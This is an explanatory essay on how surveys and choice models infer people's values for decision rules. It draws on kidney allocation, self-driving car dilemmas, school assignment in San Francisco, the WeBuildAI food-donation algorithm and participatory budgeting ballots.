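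Internal pluralism is the assumption that one person can hold several priorities about how a rule should work. Someone might want a self-driving car to save as many people as possible, save their own family, and avoid harming any group disproportionately. Each priority has a weight and gives a ranking of whole rules. A person can judge whether the car saves the most people one accident at a time, but judging whether it harms a group disproportionately requires knowing what it does in every other accident.

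An example adapted from theirs shows the consequence. Two kidneys will become available, one in May and one in June. Each time, one patient from the north and one from the south will need it, and the patients are otherwise alike. Ana has family in the north and wants northerners to get as many kidneys as possible. Ben also has family there, but he puts only 10% of the weight on that goal and 90% on each region getting one kidney. The table shows how much Ana and Ben value each possible rule.

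| May | June | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 1 | 0.10 |
| North | South | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | North | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 |

A researcher now asks who should get the kidney in May. Ana answers "north", which she prefers by 0.5 whatever happens in June. Ben prefers the north by 0.95 if the south gets the June kidney, but he prefers the south by 0.85 if the north gets it. He isn't told which will happen, so suppose he averages the two possibilities. He then favors the north by (0.95 − 0.85)/2 = 0.05. The question about June works in the same way, so Ana and Ben both answer "north" twice.

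There are no other pairs to ask about. A choice model will infer that Ana and Ben both want the north to get the two kidneys. This is Ana's favourite rule, but it is worth only 0.10 to Ben, when another rule would have been worth 0.95 to him. If Ben gave more weight to equality, the inferred rule would be even worse for him, but his answers would stay the same.

Ben's margin of 0.05 is small, so he might waver more than Ana if the researcher repeated the questions. But a careless person with Ana's priorities would waver too. Flanigan and Si prove that when the arguments for each side of a priority balance exactly across the possible rules, as they do here for Ben's concern for equality, a researcher can't learn the priority's weight from any number of pairwise answers. Asking people to compare whole rules would distinguish Ana from Ben immediately.

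Exact balance is a special case, but answers from people with less balanced priorities can mislead in another way. For example, someone might only want about 60% of kidneys to go to the north and 40% to the south. With two kidneys, they want one for each region. But giving both to the south would be further from their target than giving both to the north, so if they average over where the other kidney might go, they will answer "north" both times. Based on those answers, the model then gives the south nothing.

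The proof assumes that people treat every possible rule for the other cases alike, but real respondents may not. Someone who expects hospitals to neglect the south might answer "south" every time to compensate, and a model would wrongly classify this as a wish to favour southerners. Someone else might treat the survey as if it were the whole rule and alternate between the regions, which would look like inconsistency. Nobody has yet measured how often people do any of these things.

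This account may also help explain Bigman and Gray's results. Treating men and women equally is a requirement on the rule as a whole: its decision should not change when a man and a woman swap places. In a single accident with one of each, this requirement favours neither, so a slight preference for women could decide nearly every answer, even among people who care far more about equality.

### How forced answers distort the estimates

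Flanigan and Si treat indecision as a separate problem, which can arise even when each case can be judged alone. Their model totals the weighted reasons for A and for B separately. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent. If both are large and close together, the person is in conflict. Totals of 0.50 and 0.45 would usually mean conflict, while 0.06 and 0.01 would usually mean indifference. A Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish the two because it uses only the difference between the totals, which is 0.05 for both pairs.

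To see what forcing an answer does, they simulated 40 people choosing among candidates with five features, which each person weighted differently. A program picked informative pairs of candidates and estimated each person's weights by assuming that the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people followed that model when they had a clear preference, but used one of three shortcuts when they were undecided. The table shows how much value the resulting rule lost by the person's own standards, as a share of what was at stake.

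| What undecided people did | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by the most important feature that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because a rule can pick the best candidate even when its weights are somewhat inaccurate. The weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. People who went by their most important feature appeared to care about it even more than they did, and people who chose candidates like themselves appeared to value their own traits. If a developer only needs decisions that are good on average, forced answers may be adequate. They are much less adequate if an agency publishes the weights as the public's values, or if one very bad decision would be serious.

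### Why "cannot decide" can save questions

Letting the simulated people report indecision removed the need for shortcuts and made learning faster. Suppose patient A would gain 10 more years of life than B, but B has waited 4 years longer. If a respondent has to choose and picks A, the researcher learns only that a year of waiting counts for less than 2.5 years of life, and the figure could be 2.4 or close to zero.

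Now suppose the respondent may also say "cannot decide", and does so when the reasons on the stronger side add up to less than five thirds of those on the weaker side, as one of the simulation settings implies. That answer places a year of waiting between 1.5 and about 4.2 years of life, while choosing A would place it below that range and choosing B above it. The question now distinguishes three ranges instead of two, and the middle one covers trade-offs close to the one in the question.

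In simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, the program that used reports of indecision needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014. Forced answers left an error of 0.16, even though the simulated people who gave them answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The error was largest, at 0.34, when people could report indecision but those answers were discarded, because this removed the informative close cases. Asking whether people were indifferent or in conflict added almost nothing to a single "cannot decide" answer.

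These gains are probably larger than a real survey would achieve. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some random error, and the program chose each pair based on earlier answers. With random pairs, fewer questions would fall close to a person's trade-offs. The forced format did better when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything, but only because the simulation let them resolve their indecision without bias.

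Letting people report indecision would not have helped with Ana and Ben, because the problem there was that the questions concerned single cases. To address this, Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in words what the rule should achieve, turning each stated priority into a formula, and using comparisons mainly to estimate the weights. They have not tested this on people. To turn "treat the regions fairly" into a formula, for instance, someone would have to decide whether it means equal numbers of kidneys or equal chances for each patient, and the person who said it may not know which they meant.

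### The case for forcing a choice

People might press a "cannot decide" button to avoid thinking, a risk Flanigan and Si raise themselves. This would matter most in close cases, where a careful answer is the most tiring to give and the most informative.

The answers McElfresh and colleagues collected suggest that people don't toss a coin mainly out of laziness. On several pairs, fewer than 10 of the 62 people tossed it. They tossed it most often on the pair where 54 of 60 people agreed when they had to choose, so that question can't have been hard. But these people judged only 15 pairs. Laziness may matter more after a hundred pairs, or when each option is a page of text.

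Another argument for forced choice is that it measures leanings that people would otherwise keep to themselves. Awad and colleagues defend the Moral Machine partly by arguing that it made people choose between priorities, while a question about one factor at a time makes it easy to give the respectable answer. Nearly everyone can endorse equality between children and the elderly when they don't have to give anything up for it. This is a good reason to include some forced questions, as long as nobody mistakes a leaning for a considered view about what the rule should be. For example, the Moral Machine's users favoured people of high status in their decisions but rejected that preference on the sliders.

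Defenders also point out that some decisions have to be made. A car that cannot avoid an accident will hit someone, and Awad's team argues that society should agree beforehand on whom, however rare such accidents are. A hospital cannot leave a kidney unused because the public is torn. But a hospital can decide without making every respondent choose. It can rely on people with a settled view, ask the others to discuss the case, or draw lots. If most people would toss a coin between a patient who has three drinks a week and one who has four, the hospital can do the same. If it went by forced answers alone, it would pass over the heavier drinker every time.

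## Why do models of a rational chooser misread real people?

Letting people answer "cannot decide" removes one source of distortion, but an analyst still needs a choice model to turn the other answers into values. Nearly all these models assume that people tend to pick the option that is better by their own standards, and that their mistakes are random. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour call such a person noisily rational. In the version that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe as the most popular, the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value. For two options this gives

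P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u_A − u_B)).

Here u is the value of an option to the person. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the scale from the fatigue studies written as β and called the rationality constant. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is very large, they always pick the better option.

Random mistakes cancel out as answers accumulate. If A is better by 1 and β is 1, ten thousand answers will put the estimated gap very close to 1, even though more than a quarter of them are wrong. Now suppose the layout draws attention to a feature that favours B, adding 1.5 to B's apparent value every time. A's share falls from 73% to 38%, and the estimated gap settles at −0.5. Collecting more answers only makes the analyst more confident that B is better. Changing β can't fix this, because it moves A's share towards or away from 50% but never past it.

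### A rule with no exchange rate

The model can also go wrong when the person makes no systematic mistake at all. Imagine a respondent who always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, and looks at waiting time only to break a tie. One answer in ten is a slip. (Without any slips, the best-fitting weights would grow without limit.)

Half of the survey's pairs are ties on life-years, in which one patient has waited 2 years longer. In the other half, one patient would gain 10 more years of life and the other has waited 2 years longer. The respondent follows the rule 90% of the time in both halves, and in the formula (with β set to 1) a share of 90% corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. If a is the weight of a year of life and b the weight of a year waited, then

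2b = 2.2 and 10a − 2b = 2.2,

so b is 1.1 and a is 0.44. The model fits both halves of the survey perfectly. It also implies that one year of waiting is worth 1.1/0.44 = 2.5 years of life, which the respondent would reject, because no amount of waiting outweighs even a day of life under their rule.

The rate comes from the survey design. Changing only the pairs in which the two features conflict gives the same person very different values:

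| Conflicting pairs | Weight per year of life | Weight per year waited | One year of waiting counts as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years of life against 2 years waited | 0.44 | 1.1 | 2.5 years of life |
| 2 years of life against 2 years waited | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6 months of life |
| 1 month of life against 10 years waited | 158 | 1.1 | 2.5 days of life |

The slip rate makes no difference to the last column, provided that it is the same in both halves and below 50%.

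The error becomes visible only when somebody applies the weights to a new kind of pair. Suppose one patient would gain 1 more year of life and the other has waited 3 years longer. With the weights in the top row, the model predicts that the respondent will choose the first patient 5% of the time, but the true figure is 90%.

### How twenty people chose between patients

Some people do describe rules like this one. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. Each imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which facts about patients should count, then talked through three pairs of patients. The interviewers built the first pair from two facts the person had called relevant. They took the other two pairs from the kidney study by Boerstler's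 team, where many people had wavered over them.

One participant called years of life "the number one priority" and looked at dependents only when the life-years were close. This is a looser form of the tie-breaking rule. Other participants ignored differences they considered small, such as two years on the waiting list.

Half of the participants treated a feature in a way that a simple weight can't express, such as by applying a threshold. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Four counted waiting time only once it reached 5 to 10 years, the range that interviewers had told them was the average survival on dialysis. Two thought that children should count only if the children or the patient were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

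Eight people decided hard cases by a single feature. Given the same two patients, one person used life-years and another used waiting time, and they chose differently. Four people instead gave each patient points and added them up, which is close to a weighted sum.

The interviews also offer some support for weighted sums. When the researchers showed participants five ways of deciding, many said that giving each feature a weight matched their own method best, though none could state precise weights. However, participants tended to confuse how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide, and an explanation given to an interviewer may be tidier than the thinking behind the choice. The interviews show that people can describe thresholds and tie-breakers, but testing whether these rules determine their choices requires a model that includes them.

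### A model that follows people's rules

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage model of how a person chooses between patients. The model first learns how the person "edits" each feature, for instance by ignoring it, treating any number of dependents above zero the same, or giving less and less credit for each extra year. How the person edits one feature may depend on the value of another. The model then adds up the edited features for each patient and turns the difference between the totals into a probability of choosing one patient over the other, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

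For each of 55 people from Boerstler's two studies, the team fitted the model to 70% of the person's answers and used it to predict the other 30%. They did the same for five artificial choosers, which they had programmed with rules from the interviews.

| Model | First kidney study | Second kidney study | Artificial choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
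| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model was clearly more accurate than the weighted sum on the artificial choosers, whose rules it was designed to capture. On real people it was at most one percentage point more accurate, which is small compared with how much accuracy varied between people. Part of the reason may be that people contradict themselves on close cases, which limits how accurate any model can be.

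The two-stage model's extra detail can still be informative. For one participant, it showed that a first dependent mattered far more than a second, and that extra decades of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum captured neither pattern, yet its accuracy for this person was 76%, compared with 78% for the two-stage model.

Even the two-stage model can't represent the rule of the interviewee who looked at dependents only when life-years were close. The model edits each patient's features separately and gives each patient one score, but whether two patients' life-years are close depends on both patients. Such a rule can also produce cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

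A good fit also doesn't prove that a person uses the rule in the model. Boerstler and colleagues point out that two different models can make the same predictions, so the model that fits best may not be the one the person uses.

### Can behaviour separate wants from mistakes?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this problem would remain even if researchers could predict everything a person would ever do. Their argument runs as follows:

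1. Behaviour results from what a person wants together with how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the wants a reward function and the method a planner. The planner includes all of the person's biases, and nobody can observe either part directly.
2. Any wants whatever are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.
3. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.
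4. A sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.
5. Learning what someone wants therefore requires assumptions that no observation of their behaviour can supply.

Take a respondent who always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life. At least four explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To save as many years of life as possible | Competently |
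| To save as few years of life as possible | Wrongly, every time |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To give exactly the answers they give | Competently |

All four predict the same answer to every question, including questions that nobody has asked yet, so more data can't eliminate any of them.

Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler theory, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that works must be able to reproduce the behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn it into an explanation that treats the behaviour as a fixed habit with no wants behind it. The habit explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one available. Reversing an explanation also takes very little code, only a minus sign in front of the wants and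 another in front of the planner.

The claim that sensible explanations are more complicated is a conjecture. A sensible account of someone's biases has to specify how large each one is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price this person would pay for chocolate compared with wine. It also depends on judgments about what is rational, which differ between cultures and even within one person over time.

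This is the weakest step in the argument. A small set of goals and biases might turn out to be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, much as a few physical laws generate a vast range of events. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. The argument would still hold, because the reversed explanation would be about as simple too, so simplicity would give no reason to prefer either.

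Nobody seriously believes that the respondent wants patients to die early, but the same difficulty arises when a respondent's choices never depend on waiting time. They may consider it irrelevant, or they may overlook it. A hospital that wants to respect their values should ignore waiting time in the first case and count it in the second, but the respondent's answers could be the same in both.

### How far do added assumptions help?

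Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. It is strong enough to give an answer, but it does not allow for bias. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions about wants and planners, combined with enough data, will do better.

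Chan and colleagues tested how accurate assumptions about how people choose need to be. They used simulated people, because nobody can check an inference about a real person's wants against the truth. They started from the standard equation for making the best series of decisions and altered one part at a time to make the simulated people short-sighted, overoptimistic, too confident of their control over events, or biased in other ways. A program then inferred these simulated people's goals from their actions.

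A program that treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one farther away. The program takes this as evidence that the distant reward isn't worth much more to them.

The program often did far better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength. For short-sighted people, it did better than the noisily rational model even when it used the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness.

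Some biased people even revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational people did. In a driving simulation, the program had to work out which of four sets of goals a driver had. Its initial uncertainty was ln 4, or about 1.39. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this by only 0.004, because such drivers merged between two other cars whatever their goals. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.70, about half, because short-sighted drivers who cared a great deal about speed swerved off the road to overtake, while the others merged.

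Surveys already rely on people's mistakes to estimate how much better one option is than another. Someone who never makes a mistake will choose A over B every time, whether A is slightly better or vastly better. A Bradley-Terry model can estimate the difference only because a noisy chooser sometimes picks the worse option, and does so more often when the two are close in value.

These results support the search for better models of bias, but they don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Chan's team told the program what kind of bias each simulated person had, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Each simulated person also had only one bias, while real respondents have several at once, some perhaps still undiscovered.

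### Is there a rational person inside?

The search for better models of bias assumes that people have consistent wants underneath their biases. Many welfare economists assume this too. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Philosophers and economists call this preference purification.

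The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's earlier survey answers. They proposed estimating how much the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, then recalculating the patient's preferences without those distortions.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach pictures a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that it uses psychology to explain only errors, and does not explain how the inner agent forms consistent preferences or why we should believe it exists.

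An experiment on coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler illustrates the difficulty. Students who had just received a mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while others, who could choose between a mug and a sum of money, valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so at least one of these values seems wrong. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and an analyst could make the answers consistent by correcting either one.

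Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. Suppose we give Joe perfect reasoning, memory, information and self-control, but leave his feelings unchanged. He now knows everything about how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this still doesn't settle which is better, he will feel drawn to the more prominent one, as before, and no principle of sound reasoning forbids him to take it. His choice still depends on the display after every error has been removed, so there was no hidden preference for an analyst to recover.

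If a fully rational person must rank all the options, the improved Joe would have to invent a ranking, and it is hard to see why that ranking should count as what the real Joe wanted all along.

Defenders of purification reply that they need no inner agent, because a person's other attitudes can show which choices are mistakes. If someone wants to be healthy, knows that sugar binges are harmful and regrets each one, it is reasonable to conclude that they go against her preferences. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Their objection applies when a person's reasons don't settle which option to choose. Surveys about values probably contain many such cases, because people are often torn between considerations they have never had to weigh against each other.

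### Relying only on choices that never change

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge welfare without making claims about hidden wants. It separates the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner considers irrelevant to its merits, such as the order of the options or a number mentioned beforehand. The method ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the choice changes with the conditions, the method leaves the two options unranked.

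Suppose one person gives both typical answers in the mug experiment. They prefer the mug to $2 and prefer $9 to the mug, whether or not they own it. At $5, they would keep a mug they owned but would take the money over a mug they didn't own. Bernheim and Rangel would therefore rank the mug above $2 and below $9, but would not rank it against $5.

A rational chooser's rankings can't be circular. Suppose someone ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. If all three options were available, they couldn't choose any of them, because each ranks below another. But they have to choose something, so the circular ranking is impossible. This proof requires the person to face all three options at once, so it doesn't rule out circular rankings in a survey that shows only pairs.

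"Never" is also a demanding condition. Many people in the kidney studies changed their answer when a pair came up again, so a strict analyst would have to leave those pairs unranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard choices that people made while confused or inattentive, but analysts must then decide, once again, which choices are mistakes. If someone prefers x to y a day in advance but y to x when the moment arrives, one analyst may blame temptation for the later choice, while another may think the earlier choice was too detached from the experience. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices alone can't settle such a dispute. Their method makes the disagreement explicit but gives no answer for many of the pairs on which a hospital would most want advice.

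### When a simple model is good enough

The usual defence of simple models is that they predict well. When Cousins and colleagues tested models on real people, the weighted sum matched or came within a point of every other model, including a neural network, which can represent far more complicated rules. If a program only has to predict which film someone will pick, it may not matter that the person chooses in a different way from the model. Cousins and colleagues accept this for online recommendations, but they think the difference matters much more in medicine and criminal sentencing, where people expect reasons, and in questions such as kidney allocation, where there is no correct answer to check a prediction against.

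High accuracy is also reassuring only for the kinds of cases researchers tested. Cousins and colleagues tested each model on a random 30% of answers from the same survey, so the test pairs resembled the ones used to fit it. The weighted sum for the tie-breaking respondent would pass such a test easily and still mispredict the choice involving the patient with one extra year of life. To catch this kind of error, researchers need to hold back pairs with unusual combinations, such as a tiny gain in life against a very long wait, and check whether the fitted weights also predict those answers.

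## What happens when the public helps set rules by stating preferences?

A model that misreads people's values does more harm when the answers decide who gets a school place or which park a city builds. In some public projects, the people affected by a decision state preferences, and an algorithm combines these into an outcome or a rule. Such projects often rely on the noisily rational model of choice, and they tend to make four further assumptions:

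1. Participants know the options.
2. They have complete preferences, so they could compare any two options.
3. Reporting these preferences costs them nothing.
4. They want only their own preferences satisfied, so the best decision for the group is the one that satisfies individual preferences as fully as possible.

Nobody believes that all four are exactly true. What matters is how much goes wrong when they are false, and who suffers from it.

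### Ranking schools in San Francisco

In most American school districts, a child's address determines which public school they attend, so segregated neighbourhoods produce segregated schools. In 2011, San Francisco introduced an algorithm for assigning pupils that it hoped would reduce this segregation. Families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked. Siblings of current pupils had first priority at a school, followed by children from areas where schools had the lowest test scores, and a lottery broke ties.

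The district used a version of an algorithm called top trading cycles, which links every child to the first school on their list that still has places, and every school to the child with the highest priority there. Suppose Maya has top priority at Oak School but wants Pine, while Leo has top priority at Pine but wants Oak. The links run from Maya to Pine, from Pine to Leo, from Leo to Oak and from Oak back to Maya. When links form a loop like this, each child in it gets the school they are linked to. The algorithm then removes those children and places and repeats the process. Economists have proved that no family can get a school it likes better by submitting a list that differs from its true ranking.

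Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, interviewed 13 parents, read 128 online posts about the system and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and many parents thought it was mostly or entirely random. Some people advised one parent to list as many schools as possible, while others said listing only two would improve the chances of getting them. The second piece of advice is wrong, because shortening the list can't help and leaves the family with no say if both schools fill up.

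Learning about the schools was also hard. One parent compared going on all the school tours to a full-time job. Many parents relied on test scores or other parents' opinions, and some complained online that good schools were dismissed because of racial and class stereotypes.

| | Children with priority because of where they lived | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of schools listed | 5.5 | 11.6 |
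| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Share of pupils meeting the English standard at the school where they enrolled | 45.0% | 57.2% |

Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi suggest that the longer lists may show better-off families behaving strategically. But a family that may miss its first choice has good reason to submit a long, honest list, while one that is almost certain to get its first choice has little reason to list an eleventh school. The last row of the table is more informative. Priority gave 96% of these children the school they had put first, but on average they had put lower-scoring schools first, which a district would miss if it looked only at that percentage.

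By 2018, segregation had increased and the school board had voted to replace the system. Housing alone doesn't easily explain the increase, because many schools had become more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. But the increase doesn't by itself prove that the algorithm was responsible.

### Who bore the cost of ranking

Robertson, Albiston and colleagues (2023), in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, extended this work to neighbouring Oakland, where families could rank only six schools and local children had top priority. Over two years, they interviewed 27 parents and staff across the two districts. They call the form that answers must take a "preference language" and ask how much people can express in it, how much effort it takes to use and whether the combined answers can serve shared goals.

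A ranked list shows a school district which schools a family prefers, but not why. If a mother without a car lists only nearby schools, officials may assume she hasn't heard of the better ones and send her more information, even though she needs a bus to reach them.

Ranking schools was hardest for families with little time or money. One single mother took a week-long class to learn how to apply and what to look for in a school. Tours often required time off work and childcare. Until shortly before the study, parents in San Francisco had to hand in their lists in person, and those who missed the deadline had fewer places to choose from. Some recent arrivals did not know they could apply to several schools. Better-off parents also spent many hours on research, but they could more easily spare the time, and the information online seemed to be written for them.

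The first study probably understated this inequality. Twelve of its 13 interviewees gave details of their education, and all 12 came from households where someone had a university degree. The Oakland interviews deliberately included more low-income parents and parents with limited English.

One remedy is to offer each family a short list of schools. Robertson, Albiston and colleagues point out that people who find it harder to research schools are at a greater disadvantage when there are more schools to research. Offering only one school would remove that disadvantage, but it would leave families with no choice. As a compromise, San Francisco's replacement plan lets families choose among the schools in a zone, with each zone drawn to reflect the city's diversity.

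### Building a model of each person and letting the models vote

Participants in the next project were not asked what they wanted for themselves. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations design an algorithm to recommend recipients. It worked as follows:

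1. The team chose eight factors from earlier interviews about fairness, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area an organisation served and the number of weeks since its last donation.
2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients while thinking aloud. The team used the answers to estimate a weight for each factor, with Thurstone's model of random error.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote a rule of their own, giving points for each factor, and tried it on a few new pairs. Most then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the first model.
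4. These 15 people saw graphs of both models, without being told which was which, and the cases where the models disagreed. They then picked the one that represented them better.
5. For each donation, every person's model ranked all the available recipients. A recipient got no points from a model that ranked it last, one point if it was second to last, and so on up the list. This is called a Borda count.
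6. A member of staff saw the 12 recipients with the most points and made the final decision.

Each group's votes had a different weight. Nearly all the participants wanted the charity's staff to have the most influence because staff knew the whole operation. On average, participants gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since there were three models for staff and six for donors, each staff member's model had more than eight times the weight of a donor's.

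Participants said comparing pairs felt emotional because it made them think of real organisations, while one volunteer said writing rules felt "robotic". She noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing her rule, she decided that size should not matter.

A manager at the charity found that the format changed what she paid attention to. Comparisons made her think about daily problems such as travel time, but her written rule favoured poor areas. She chose the model based on her comparisons, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Her two models differed much as answers did in the road safety experiment, where people weighted lives and money differently depending on the format. Unlike them, she could examine both sets of weights and decide which to endorse.

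Of the 15 people who chose between two models, 10 preferred the one based on comparisons and 5 preferred their own rule. One of the five picked a rule that predicted 76% of his answers over a model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case judgments, so he did not think a model had to match his own comparisons.

Lee and colleagues then ran the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations:

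| | Staff decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all receive the same, 100 = one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Typical poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Typical distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on all four measures, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from participation. Staff tended to remember organisations they had recently given to, while the software considered every eligible recipient each time. Choosing recipients at random reduced inequality even further, to 32, though it did not favour poorer areas. A formula written by the staff alone might have done as well as the one combining everybody's models, but the team did not test one. The results are simulated, so they do not show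 whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

All the participants said the process increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity. Robertson, Albiston and colleagues warn that a procedure can seem fair without being fair, and can make people accept bad outcomes. In this case, the people who ate the food had no models of their own. The team left them out because they generally knew nothing about how the donations worked and the charity did not have their contact details. Instead, the team relied on the recipient organisations to speak for them.

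### How the ballot affects a public budget

Most participatory budgeting ballots let each voter approve up to a fixed number of projects. On others, voters rank the projects or cast a knapsack vote, in which they choose a set of projects that fits within the budget.

*Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting* (Benade, Nath and colleagues, 2017) proves that a knapsack vote can be almost useless in the worst case, even though it seems to contain more information than simple approval because it makes voters consider costs. Suppose there are 100 voters and 10 projects, and each project would use up the whole budget, so every voter can pick only one. If each project gets 10 votes, the ballots give no reason to prefer any of them.

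Now suppose that the 10 people who voted for a library care about nothing else, while the other 90 value the library as much as the project they voted for. If each voter has one unit of value to divide among the projects, the library is worth 10 + 90 × ½ = 55 in total, and every other project is worth only 10 × ½ = 5. The ballots would look the same if the swimming pool were the project everyone liked, so no method of counting them could reliably find the best project. Choosing at random would produce an average value of 10, less than a fifth of the library's.

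The team compares ballots by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best possible outcome's value to the average value of the chosen one. With m projects, the distortion of knapsack votes grows in proportion to m. Choosing a project at random without asking anyone has a distortion of at most m, so in this sense knapsack votes barely help. For rankings, the distortion grows roughly with the square root of m, because a ranking can show that a project is many people's second choice. It grows even more slowly when people approve every project whose value to them is above a set threshold, but then they have to judge, for instance, whether a playground provides a tenth of the total value they would get from all the projects.

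Defenders of knapsack voting make a different assumption about value. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that knapsack voting produces the greatest total satisfaction and gives no one a reason to lie if projects can receive partial funding and voters are happier the closer the result is to their ideal budget. Benade and colleagues reply that voters usually also value some projects that didn't fit into their own budget, like the library in the example. The two mathematical results are compatible, and which one is relevant depends on how much people care about projects they left out.

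Experiments can show which ballots people find easy. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports that in a 2015 Boston vote, people took a median of 61 seconds to approve up to four of ten projects and 70 seconds to complete the knapsack ballot. Comparing four pairs of projects by value for money took 14 seconds but produced far less information. The knapsack ballot had a timing advantage because voters had already read about the projects for the approval vote.

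In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023), Fairstein, Benadè and Gal assigned about 1,800 online workers to one of six ballot formats in one of four imaginary elections with real projects. Approving a fixed number of projects was the fastest format and was rated among the easiest. Ranking projects by value for money was the slowest and hardest. People who divided 100 points among the projects were the least able to answer simple questions about their own vote. People also felt that approval expressed their preferences best, although it records less than a ranking or a division of points. Each person used only one format, so they may have been reporting how comfortable they felt rather than how much they could express. The formats took similar amounts of time except for value-for-money ranking, and *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*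 (2023) notes that approval's advantage was not large.

Whether the ballot format affected the outcome depended on how the votes were counted. Most cities fund the most popular project first, then the next, until the money runs out. Fairstein and colleagues found that different ballots led to different sets of projects under this method. They also tried the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. With a budget of $500,000 and 1,000 voters, each controls $500, so 100 people who want a $50,000 playground can pay for it even if nobody else wants it. Under equal shares, nearly the same projects won whichever ballot people used, and counting only a quarter to a half of the votes rarely changed the result. This stability is useful when turnout is low, but it doesn't show that the winning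 projects were the ones people valued most, and it can't correct for differences between those who vote and those who don't.

Paid workers in an imaginary city have little at stake, but *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) uses data from real elections, including 17 in which the same people filled in both an approval ballot and a knapsack ballot. In 13 of these, the projects people selected cost significantly more on average when they voted by approval, and in 2 they cost significantly less. Across all 17, the average difference was about 4% of the budget. Among 124 official ballots, those with more projects took longer to complete, but people did not abandon them more often.

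People can select cheaper projects on a knapsack ballot even when their preferences haven't changed, because after choosing their favourites they may have only enough of the budget left for something small. Gelauff and Goel isolated this effect by using people's rankings from 31 elections to work out how the same person would fill in each kind of ballot. Approving the top four projects still tended to produce costlier selections in 23 elections, and cheaper ones in 2. So part of the difference comes from the ballots' rules and would occur even if every voter were perfectly consistent.

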